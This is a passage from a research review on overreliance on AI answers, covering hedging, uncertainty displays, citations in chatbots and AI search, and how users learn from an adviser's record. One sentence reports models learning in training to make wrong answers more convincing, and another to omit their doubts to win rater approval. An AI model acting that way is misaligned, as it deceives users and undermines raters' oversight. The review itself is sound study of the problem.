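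Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers they came with. They raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. People who saw them were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question, and less likely to blame the AI. All these comparisons of right and wrong answers are exploratory and have wide margins of error, so this account of the two wordings is only a plausible guess.

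### Hedges on every answer and hedges on wrong answers

A hedge can reduce overreliance by lowering trust in every answer or only in the wrong ones. These two effects can change the user's accuracy in very different ways.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right. A user accepts every unhedged answer and half of the hedged ones. The table compares ways of placing the hedges.

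| | No hedges | All 100 answers | The 30 wrong answers | 20 right and 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 30 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 35 | 0 | 10 |
| Final score if the user picks the other option | 70 | 50 | 85 | 70 |
| Final score if the user looks up each rejected answer | 70 | 85 | 85 | 80 |
| Answers to look up | 0 | 50 | 15 | 20 |

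Hedging every answer halves overreliance, as does hedging only the wrong ones. But hedging every answer also makes the user reject 35 right answers. This is more than the number of wrong answers it stops the user from accepting, so the score falls by 20 points.

The last column is more realistic, because no model knows exactly which of its answers are wrong. Here the hedges find two-thirds of the errors, but also fall on two-sevenths of the right answers, and the user gains nothing. In general, if the user rejects a share r of the hedged answers and picks the other option:

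change in score = r × (wrong answers hedged − right answers hedged)

Hedging therefore helps only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. That condition is harder to meet as models improve. If a model were right 95 times out of 100 and hedged just as selectively, about 27 of its 30 or so hedged answers would be right, and the user would lose about 12 points by rejecting half of them.

If the user checks each doubtful answer and always finds the truth, even hedging every answer raises the score to 85, though this takes 50 searches. This is probably why random hedges helped in the medical experiment, where people could use the web. A hedge placed at random can still help someone who can check the answer, and better targeting mostly saves that person time.

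Poelitz and colleagues directly compared well-placed and badly placed hedges. They showed 210 people recordings from the puzzle task and asked whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, people who couldn't see the board accepted 78% of the wrong moves and had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages for moves they knew were wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones.

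Only someone who already knows the answers can place hedges that well. In another condition, the researchers placed the same hedge according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones (an AUC of about 0.55). People deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions didn't improve. People seem to have taken the hedges seriously in both conditions, and the difference was in where the hedges appeared.

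Fregosi and colleagues found that misplaced confidence labels can remove most of the benefit of AI advice. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering, people saw advice from a scripted AI that was right half the time, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. People's accuracy rose by 20 points when high confidence went with right advice and low confidence with wrong advice, but by two points when the labels were reversed.

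Labelling correct advice as low-confidence was especially harmful. People who had started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice more often than not when it was labelled high-confidence, but mostly rejected it when it was labelled low-confidence. The researchers used different puzzles for the two kinds of label, in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. The labels they tested were also either perfectly right or perfectly backwards, while a real system's labels would fall somewhere in between. A user who saw enough outcomes might learn to correct for a consistent bias.

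The simplest way to put a warning on every answer is to repeat the same disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 people, who answered two hard law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

The reminder reduced both overreliance and underreliance on the law school questions, where readers could verify an argument by going back to the passage. It did not improve people's choices about when to rely on advice about the number of chickpeas in a jar, which they couldn't verify from a photograph. The medical experiment showed the same pattern, with a web search in place of careful reading. People may stop noticing a fixed reminder after seeing it many times, and this experiment gave them only four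 questions.

### Marking doubtful words and steps

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong in one place, so a single hedge does little to show readers what to check. Developers can instead mark the doubtful parts. This worked well in the car-shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, where numbers marked in red led many people to repeat a search and find the error.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing a model's uncertainty, using 192 people and eight medical questions like those in the 2024 experiment. Everyone saw the same answers from a small version of GPT-4o, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a red bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it,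 each with its own score. A fourth saw individual words shaded in darker red when the model had given them a lower probability.

| | No marking | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

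Marking individual words raised people's overall agreement with the AI to 73%, compared with 67% without marking. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. The other two formats barely changed agreement but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the three formats made people significantly more accurate.

Word-level shading may falsely reassure readers, because most of an answer has little or no red, which can look like approval. A word's probability measures how likely the model was to choose that word over others, not whether the sentence is true. A model can give a high probability to the next word in a false sentence, or split the probability between two synonyms that are equally true. In the car-shopping tool, the uncertain text was often the number people needed, so a red mark was easier to use. In the medical experiment, some of the people who saw shaded words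 called them a guide to what to check, and others called them visual noise.

The diagram of arguments had a different side effect, reducing how much people checked the answers. People who saw it clicked on a source link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marking, and ran fewer web searches (25% compared with 34%). They may have felt that studying the scores was a kind of checking, but the scores came from the same model as the answer, so they weren't an independent check. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper also gives click rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones in the same group, which can't average 32%.

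Villavicencio and colleagues attribute these results to the level of detail, but the formats differed in other ways. The shading came from the model's word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used scores that the model reported about itself. A plain list of arguments with scores might not have discouraged checking the way the interactive diagram did. The researchers also did not select or correct the scores for accuracy. The experiment therefore tests uncertainty displays that developers can easily build today, and a better-calibrated signal might help more.

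Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting uncertain words. On the law school questions, the highlighting helped people reject bad advice, but they also tended to use less of the good advice. Highlighting raised reliance in one experiment and lowered it in another, and it didn't clearly help people tell good advice from bad in either.

All these participants were members of the public, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. A doctor, by contrast, may know at once whether a doubtful dose shown in red is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of breast cancer care by Rezaeian and colleagues as evidence that the effect of showing uncertainty depends on the user's background.

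### Confidence labels in a chat window

After their interviews, Warren and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation, about snake plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw only the answer, some saw source icons, and others saw high or low confidence as a label, a percentage, a chat bubble or a phrase alongside sources.

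On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. Confidence markers and actual correctness therefore each changed people's ratings by only 0.15 points.

The marker also raised or lowered belief in right answers about as much as in wrong ones, so it didn't help people see which answers were wrong. This is expected because the researchers assigned confidence independently of accuracy, and people looking at a screenshot had little opportunity to check the answers.

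The type of indicator no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was right. Someone who knows that the dose is wrong doesn't need a label that predicts whether it is, so this result is weaker evidence against the indicators than it seems. The label should matter for the next answer, but nobody in this experiment saw a next answer. There was a small sign that it might, as trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence marker and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one, averaged over right and wrong answers.

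### Whether users will put up with honest doubt

A company might object that hedging drives users away, and there is some evidence that it does. First-person hedges made people less inclined to use the medical search engine, and one participant called it too "non-committal" to trust. In the logic experiment, people rated highly confident advice at 2.48 out of 4 for usefulness and slightly confident advice at 1.87. Matching confidence to accuracy made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 compared with 2.09). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

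If the people who rate answers during training share these preferences and reward confident answers, the model could learn to leave out its doubts. The models studied by Wen and colleagues learned in a similar way to make wrong answers more convincing. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work that gives raters' preference for confidence as one reason models are overconfident.

However, in a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday questions. Respondents may have somewhat overstated their interest, since asking a chatbot how confident it was ranked among their least common ways of checking answers. But the interviews suggest that users also resent false confidence once they discover it. One interviewee said that a confident error would make him "very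 mad" and that he would probably stop using AI.

I think the objection is much stronger against frequent hedging than against hedging in general. The medical search engine hedged half of its answers, including half of the right ones, so people had reason to find it unhelpful. A model that is right 95% of the time and hedges only its most doubtful answers would rarely say "I'm not sure". Impersonal hedges might also be a compromise, since they did not reduce people's wish to use the system, though they did less for accuracy.

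The commercial cost is still uncertain, because these experiments lasted minutes and users often never learn that a confident answer was wrong. A company whose chatbot confidently gives 1859 as the year a canal opened will lose a user's trust only if that user later learns that the date is wrong.

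## Citations and links

A friend who says that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 may be guessing. If the friend adds that the date comes from a particular encyclopedia, guessing becomes riskier, because you could look it up. Sperber and Michaelian, who disagree about much else, both accept that the prospect of later exposure helps to keep speakers honest. The risk to a speaker who names a false source is roughly:

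deterrent = chance of a check × chance that the check exposes the error × cost of exposure

If any of these is zero, naming a source deters nothing. Among people, a few listeners who check sources can protect everyone else, because a speaker caught inventing sources gets a reputation for it. Listeners therefore have some reason to believe a person who names a source, even if they never look it up.

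A language model has no reputation to lose, so the last term is close to zero no matter how many people check. Most chatbot replies are also written for one reader, so one user's check does little to protect another. A link still helps a reader who opens it, but an unopened link is a much weaker reason to believe a chatbot than to believe a friend.

### Trust in answers with citations

The philosopher Annette Baier linked trust to a lack of monitoring. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chatbots in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They predicted that citations would raise trust by making answers possible to check, and that people who did check would trust the answers less.

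In one experiment, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4, cut to three sentences and shown with zero, one or five citations. The citations came from a Google search run after GPT-4 had answered, so it had not used those pages. Some participants instead saw citations to random pages found for other people's questions.

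Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. That puts trust with random citations only 0.13 points above trust with none.

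Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but the difference of 0.13 points is weak support. They don't report a direct test of this difference, and the two estimates used to calculate it each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

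The lower trust in random citations is puzzling because they looked the same as relevant ones unless readers checked them. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and readers saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For checking alone to explain the 0.27-point gap, it would have had to lower trust in those answers by nearly three points each. Yet answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55, and people who had found a random citation did not trust later answers noticeably less. The gap probably reflects chance differences between the groups. If so, the conclusion that any citation raises trust may well be right, but the regression is poor evidence for it.

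Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one: 59 of the 101 who saw five citations per answer and 24 of the 96 who saw one. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.058 fewer checks per answer. Ding and colleagues describe this as a fall in trust when people checked, but they did not assign anyone to check, so they can't show that checking lowered trust. A reader may check because the answer already seems doubtful, or may start to doubt it after seeing an irrelevant address.

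Doubt probably came before the check in many cases, as the mechanic example predicts. The relationship held after Ding and colleagues adjusted for whether the citations were random, so irrelevant addresses are unlikely to explain all of it. To settle the question, researchers would have to make randomly chosen readers open the source. A "check" here meant only moving the mouse over a number, which revealed an address but no text from the source.

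### Links in AI search

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real queries in seven countries in late 2024 to measure how often people would see one. Google returned an AI answer to 42% of the queries in the United States and 33% in Brazil. Across the seven countries, it returned one for 51% of health queries but only 5% of shopping queries and 1% of Covid queries.

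Exposure to AI search answers has grown since. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025. The share of US queries that returned AI answers rose from 42% to 67%, and the number of countries with AI answers rose from 7 to 229. Changes in what people search for can't explain this growth, because the queries were identical. AI answers to Covid queries showed references half of the time, compared with 92% for other queries.

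In spring 2024, months before they measured exposure, Li and Aral ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults, roughly representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read nine answers that Google's AI had written to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. They rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share each answer. Every group read the same text, so only the label and the added features differed.

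| Change from a plain answer labelled as AI | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| With links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With other users' feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These effects are small. Trust in AI search was 0.04 of a point lower than trust in ordinary search. When Li and Aral shuffled the group assignments at random, a difference at least that large appeared in 27% of the shuffles. The evidence is stronger for the difference in willingness to share and for the effect of links.

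Li and Aral also tested whether the quality of the links mattered. In some answers, they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust fell by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. However, the other links in each answer still worked, and readers had to click on the bad one to discover the problem. The experiment therefore shows that a single bad link goes unnoticed, but not that people would trust an answer after finding that its sources were false.

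One of Google's own mistakes is a more striking example. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, its AI suggested raising spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in the answer on this topic, although anyone who opened the article would have seen that it was about the opposite problem.

People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page. They spent the most time on the first page, but a bad link there made no detectable difference to their trust either.

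Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, people who had never worked in technology, and Democrats. Yet people with degrees, technology workers, frequent AI users and Republicans trusted AI search more overall. Li and Aral also conclude that links had more influence on people with little experience of AI, but in their analysis they found no significant difference by how often people used it.

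Their result for highlighting needs a similar qualification. They write that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but no participant saw highlighting for high confidence alone. Some answers had both green (supported) and orange (doubtful) passages, and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. The researchers had marked claims in orange when they found conflicting evidence online. They had told participants that orange meant Google had found different content or none, so lower trust was a sensible response.

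### Whether the cited page supports the claim

A link's value to a reader who doesn't open it depends on how often linked pages support the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes cited pages that don't exist from pages that exist but don't support the claim. A page may also support a claim that is false.

Chatbots that search the web now rarely cite invented pages. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from all four companies. They found that 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were invented.

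Real pages that don't support the claim are much more common, though estimates vary widely:

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023, four AI search engines | Citations that supported their sentence | 74.5% |
| A benchmark of research agents and chatbots with search | Citations that supported their claim | 78% to 94% |
| Google AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Claims that any cited page supported | 89% |
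| Four chatbots, 2026 | Claims that the link right after them supported | 30% to 46% |

The 2023 figure comes from *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), and the benchmark range comes from the work on reference hallucinations. The findings in the last two rows come from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and from Amani and colleagues.

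Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from what each team counted. An AI Overview typically cites eight pages, and Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any of them backed it up. Amani and colleagues' range counts only claims supported by the link directly after them, and many other claims had support elsewhere among the cited pages. The stricter count is closer to how readers check claims, since someone who doubts a sentence will usually click only the link beside it.

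*DeepTRACE* (2025) found that AI search tools often cite an irrelevant page even when a supporting one exists, so a reader who finds nothing relevant behind a link has not shown that the claim is false. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with one another for 4.1%, and did not address the claim for another 7.0%.

A source's support for a claim is nevertheless a useful sign that the claim is true. Amani and colleagues found that at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the chatbot had retrieved, cited or not. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while claims supported by the nearest citation scored 3.47.

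Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites had little to do with whether the summary matched them. Looking only at a website's name is a natural form of source vigilance and saves time, but it doesn't reliably show whether the summary matches the source. Even when a link goes to a respected newspaper, the reader has to open the article to find out whether the newspaper printed the claim.

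### How often people open the page

People rarely click on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

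Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each Overview, so the true rate may be slightly higher. Their data are also observational, and Google may show Overviews for searches that need fewer clicks anyway. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so the summaries seem to cause at least part of the drop.

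People may open links more often in a chatbot, especially when they have a reason to look. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Rates were highest with ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the students clicked on few references even though their task was to judge accuracy.

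Suppose a language model tells 100 people that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and links to a page that gives the correct date, 1869. One of them would open the page at the rate for AI Overviews, and about 12 would at the students' rate for ChatGPT. Even those who open it may miss the mistake, because the page probably also mentions 1859 as the year digging began, and a hurried reader could take that as confirmation.

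People may be more likely to check a source when the answer is hedged. In a pilot study presented at a 2025 workshop, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer had a button that opened a source, which was either relevant or plainly unrelated. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others.

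In a study of six people, Sohn and colleagues found that hedges lowered adoption of the chatbot's answers from 60% to 50% with unrelated sources and from 63% to 57% with relevant ones. They conclude that hedges reduced adoption when the source was unrelated and had little effect when it was relevant. The data don't support such a sharp contrast, because with 60 answers in each condition, the drops were six answers and four.

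The participants' behaviour after opening a source is more informative, though just as preliminary. They adopted 58% of the answers when the source was relevant and 16% when it was unrelated, so people seem able to recognise an obvious mismatch. But an unrelated page is not evidence against an answer, and the researchers balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions, so participants probably rejected many correct answers along with the false ones.

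### When sources reduce reliance on wrong answers

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. If links make people more trusting regardless of what they lead to, the sources should have raised agreement with both.

Part of the conflict comes from differences in what each team measured. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral report average trust ratings, but don't compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones. Average trust can rise even as people catch more errors. The rest of the conflict depends on whether readers opened the sources and what they could learn from them.

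| | Cited pages | Checking by readers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Real and relevant | Some opened them | Fewer wrong answers accepted, more right ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant or random | Saw the address for 10% of answers | Higher average trust |
| Li and Aral | Mostly real, with one bad link in some answers | Did not react to the bad link | Higher average trust |
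| Sohn and colleagues | Relevant or unrelated | Opened the source for half of the answers | Few answers accepted after an unrelated page |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a wrong answer came with a real page on the same subject, which would often contradict it, so anyone who opened the page could learn that the answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues report that participants who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. These participants chose to verify, so they may have been more careful to begin with. But Kim and colleagues assigned sources at random, so providing them caused the 10-point drop in agreement with wrong answers.

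A random page about another subject or a broken link could neither confirm nor contradict an answer. Seeing a citation made readers who never opened the sources slightly more trusting. When a chatbot attaches links to nearly every answer, their presence is almost no help in telling which answers are right.

The benefit that Kim and colleagues found may therefore be smaller in everyday use. Their participants answered difficult questions in an experiment, with relevant pages one click away. If people open sources as rarely as they do in AI Overviews, almost everyone who gets a wrong answer will see a reassuring link without opening the page that contradicts the answer.

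Designers could make checking easier by letting readers click from each claim to a specific passage in a source, as Aral and colleagues recommend. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a related display that matched each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less with this display but relied on it about as much as before. Many barely edited the model's text in the time they had, so the test may have been too short to show whether lower trust would change their behavior.

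## Learning from an adviser's errors

A user who never opens the link may still find out later that an answer was wrong. For example, a student might write in an essay that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 because a chatbot said so, and a teacher might correct the date to 1869. The correction comes too late for that essay, but the student can rely on the chatbot less next time. How much less should depend on how sure the chatbot sounded and how often it has been right before.

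### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

When people judge other people, a mistake reduces a confident speaker's credibility more than a hesitant speaker's. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports this result from two experiments. In one, described in The Psychologist, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the hesitant one more credible.

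MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on a speaker's confidence only until they see how well it matches the facts, and then judge the speaker by that match.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, treat confidence as a kind of promise, in which a speaker who sounds sure accepts being penalised if wrong. Their participants got the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. In other experiments, participants chose between advisers who differed in either confidence or competence. The confident adviser lost more trust after a mistake than the competent one did, so people seem to penalise the false assurance as well as the error.

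By this reasoning, when a chatbot rarely hedges, people should lose a good deal of trust in it each time they notice a mistake, but many mistakes go unnoticed.

### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

People can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones even if nobody reveals the right answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger found this in 2000 in a study where advisers estimated the dates of historical events, giving a best guess and a range. Jones and colleagues describe how the judges may have done it. An adviser who says that the Suez Canal opened somewhere between 1500 and 2000 admits to knowing little, and one who says 1650 unintentionally shows the same. One who says 1868 may jog the judge's own faint memory of the date, which then makes the judge think better of the adviser.

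Agreement is another clue, and it works even when advisers only choose between two options. If judge and adviser answer independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the judge's accuracy and b is the adviser's. A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. Judges can better distinguish the two advisers by giving more weight to questions on which they feel sure. If they are right 90% of the time on those questions, the agreement rates are 74% and 58%.

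Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people do something like this. They had 46 people judge which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, then hear a recorded opinion from one of four advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

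Both groups gave more weight to accurate advisers and to those whose confidence reflected how likely they were to be right. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups, but with only 23 people in each, they could easily have missed one.

This method fails when judge and adviser make the same mistakes. In a second experiment, one adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, because she was usually right when the participant was wrong. Another agreed 80% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, because she shared most of the participant's errors. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy influenced their answers somewhat, but less than agreement did. Even participants with feedback gave the advisers extra credit for agreeing.

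Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are likely to repeat some common misconceptions. A user who shares one of these misconceptions will take the error as evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

### Four right or four wrong answers from a language model

In Experiments 1 to 3 (123, 128 and 420 students), Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from a language model's track record, with and without feedback. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations (Experiment 3 left out the half-right record). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant.

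In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model had to talk them out of a correct answer. Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

The table shows how often participants ended up on the model's side in the final round.

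| | Feedback | All four right | Half right | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, conversation (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, conversation (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct participants, conversation (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| Confident and correct participants, conversation (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | | 48% |
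| Confident and correct participants, hint only (Experiment 3) | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| Confident and correct participants, hint only (Experiment 3) | No | 19% | | 16% |

With feedback, people relied on the model much less after four wrong answers than after four right ones. Without feedback, the wrong answers did not reduce their reliance. In Experiment 3, people without feedback relied slightly more on the model that had been wrong, though this could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues ran Experiments 1 and 2 at different times, so the students in them might have differed. In Experiment 3, however, the researchers assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

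The 61% figure overstates the model's influence because participants in Experiment 1 were close to guessing on the final question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. In Experiment 3, chance would account for only about 3%, and the model's 21% success rate after four exposed errors was not significantly higher than that.

People without feedback resisted many of the false arguments when they first heard them. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet those who had been hearing false arguments were no more suspicious in the final round. A disagreement is weak evidence of a bad adviser when the person never learns who was right. Participants in Experiment 2 also had some sense afterwards of how often the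 model was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the frequency of its errors at 3.0 if it had always been right and 4.0 if it had always been wrong, but this impression did not change how far they followed it.

The results without feedback conflict with those of Yaniv and Kleinberger and of Pescetelli and Yeung, partly because of the design. Jones and colleagues picked early questions so that each participant was confident on all of them but right on only half. This makes a 0.5 in the formula above, so the agreement rate is 50% however good the adviser is. Giving more weight to confident answers would not have helped either, because participants felt about as certain of their wrong answers as of their right ones. They could therefore judge the model only by its arguments.

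Everyday users may notice when a chatbot contradicts something they know well. The experiments therefore show only that people did not recognize a model's bad record from its arguments alone, not that people can never learn without feedback.

Feedback in daily life is also slower and less clear than in Experiment 1. Advice about a diet or an investment may take years to prove right or wrong, and a job application could be rejected for many reasons besides the chatbot's help with the cover letter. Some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

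### Trust lost and trust gained

Jones and colleagues had expected people to start wary and to defer to the model only after it had proved itself. The results of Experiments 1 and 2 instead fit their conclusion that people start with high trust and then lose it. Unsure participants who had no feedback followed the model about 89% of the time, which left little room for a perfect record to raise the rate; it reached 95%. A record of errors lowered the rate by 28 points.

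The results for hints were similar. With feedback, people who saw wrong hints followed 29% of the hints that contradicted them in the first round and 4% in the fourth. Among people who saw correct hints, the rate fell only from 32% to 28%.

A good record seems to matter more to people with firm beliefs. In Experiment 3, the model with four right answers persuaded 67% of participants who had feedback, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Experiment 2 may have hidden such gains because its starting level of 89% left almost no room for improvement.

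Part of this rise may have come from participants learning, through feedback, that two of their own surest answers were wrong. That gave them good reason to take the next objection seriously. But they learned this whether the model had been right or wrong, so it can't explain the gap between 67% and 21%.

### Track record as a simple cue

The effect of a good record could come from something like a personal relationship, in which users come to trust an assistant that has explained things well. A simpler possibility is cue learning. Users could learn that the adviser's answers tend to be right the way people learn that a falling barometer means rain, without trusting either one as a person.

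Jones and colleagues included the hints to separate these explanations. A hint offers no argument or rapport, so if the record mattered only through conversation, it should not have affected how often people followed hints. But with feedback, people followed the hint 25% of the time after a good record and 6% after a bad one.

Whether the record mattered more in conversations than with hints depends on the measure. Its effect was 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 with hints. A good record multiplied the model's odds by about eight in conversations and about five with hints, and the planned test, which used odds, found no significant difference. A secondary test on changes in confidence found a larger effect for conversations, but only just. Cue learning therefore explains much of the effect, though conversation may add something.

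A pure cue account does not easily explain why a perfect record barely helped the human advisers in Experiment 4, since their record was as good a cue as GPT-5's. Besides the advisers' poor arguments, another reason may be that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person.

### Noticing that stated confidence is too high or too low

A track record gives a user one overall impression of an adviser. If the adviser also states its confidence, the user can learn how often it is right when its stated confidence is 90% or 60%, which is more useful.

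Older work suggested that people rarely notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Afterwards, participants said whether the AI had been underconfident, overconfident or about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed, as did 29% of those with the underconfident one. Both rates are below the 33% expected from random guessing, because most people assumed that the stated confidence was accurate.

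Misplaced confidence made advice less helpful. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the confidence numbers were right on average, but by only 7.2 points when they were too high and 6.5 when they were too low.

In a second experiment with 126 people, the researchers told participants how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters then recognised the mismatch. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were right 70% of the time, and rejected too much good advice. Their results did not significantly improve. Because participants got the warning and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which caused the distrust.

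### Fifty rounds with feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people feedback and more practice. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI said was more common and how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The AI was simulated, without a language model, and was right half the time. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence numbers meant.

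For one group, the best strategy was to accept answers when the AI's stated confidence was above 50%. The best cut-off was 75% for the group with an overconfident AI and 25% for the group with an underconfident one. A fourth group had an AI whose answers were more likely to be right when its stated confidence was low.

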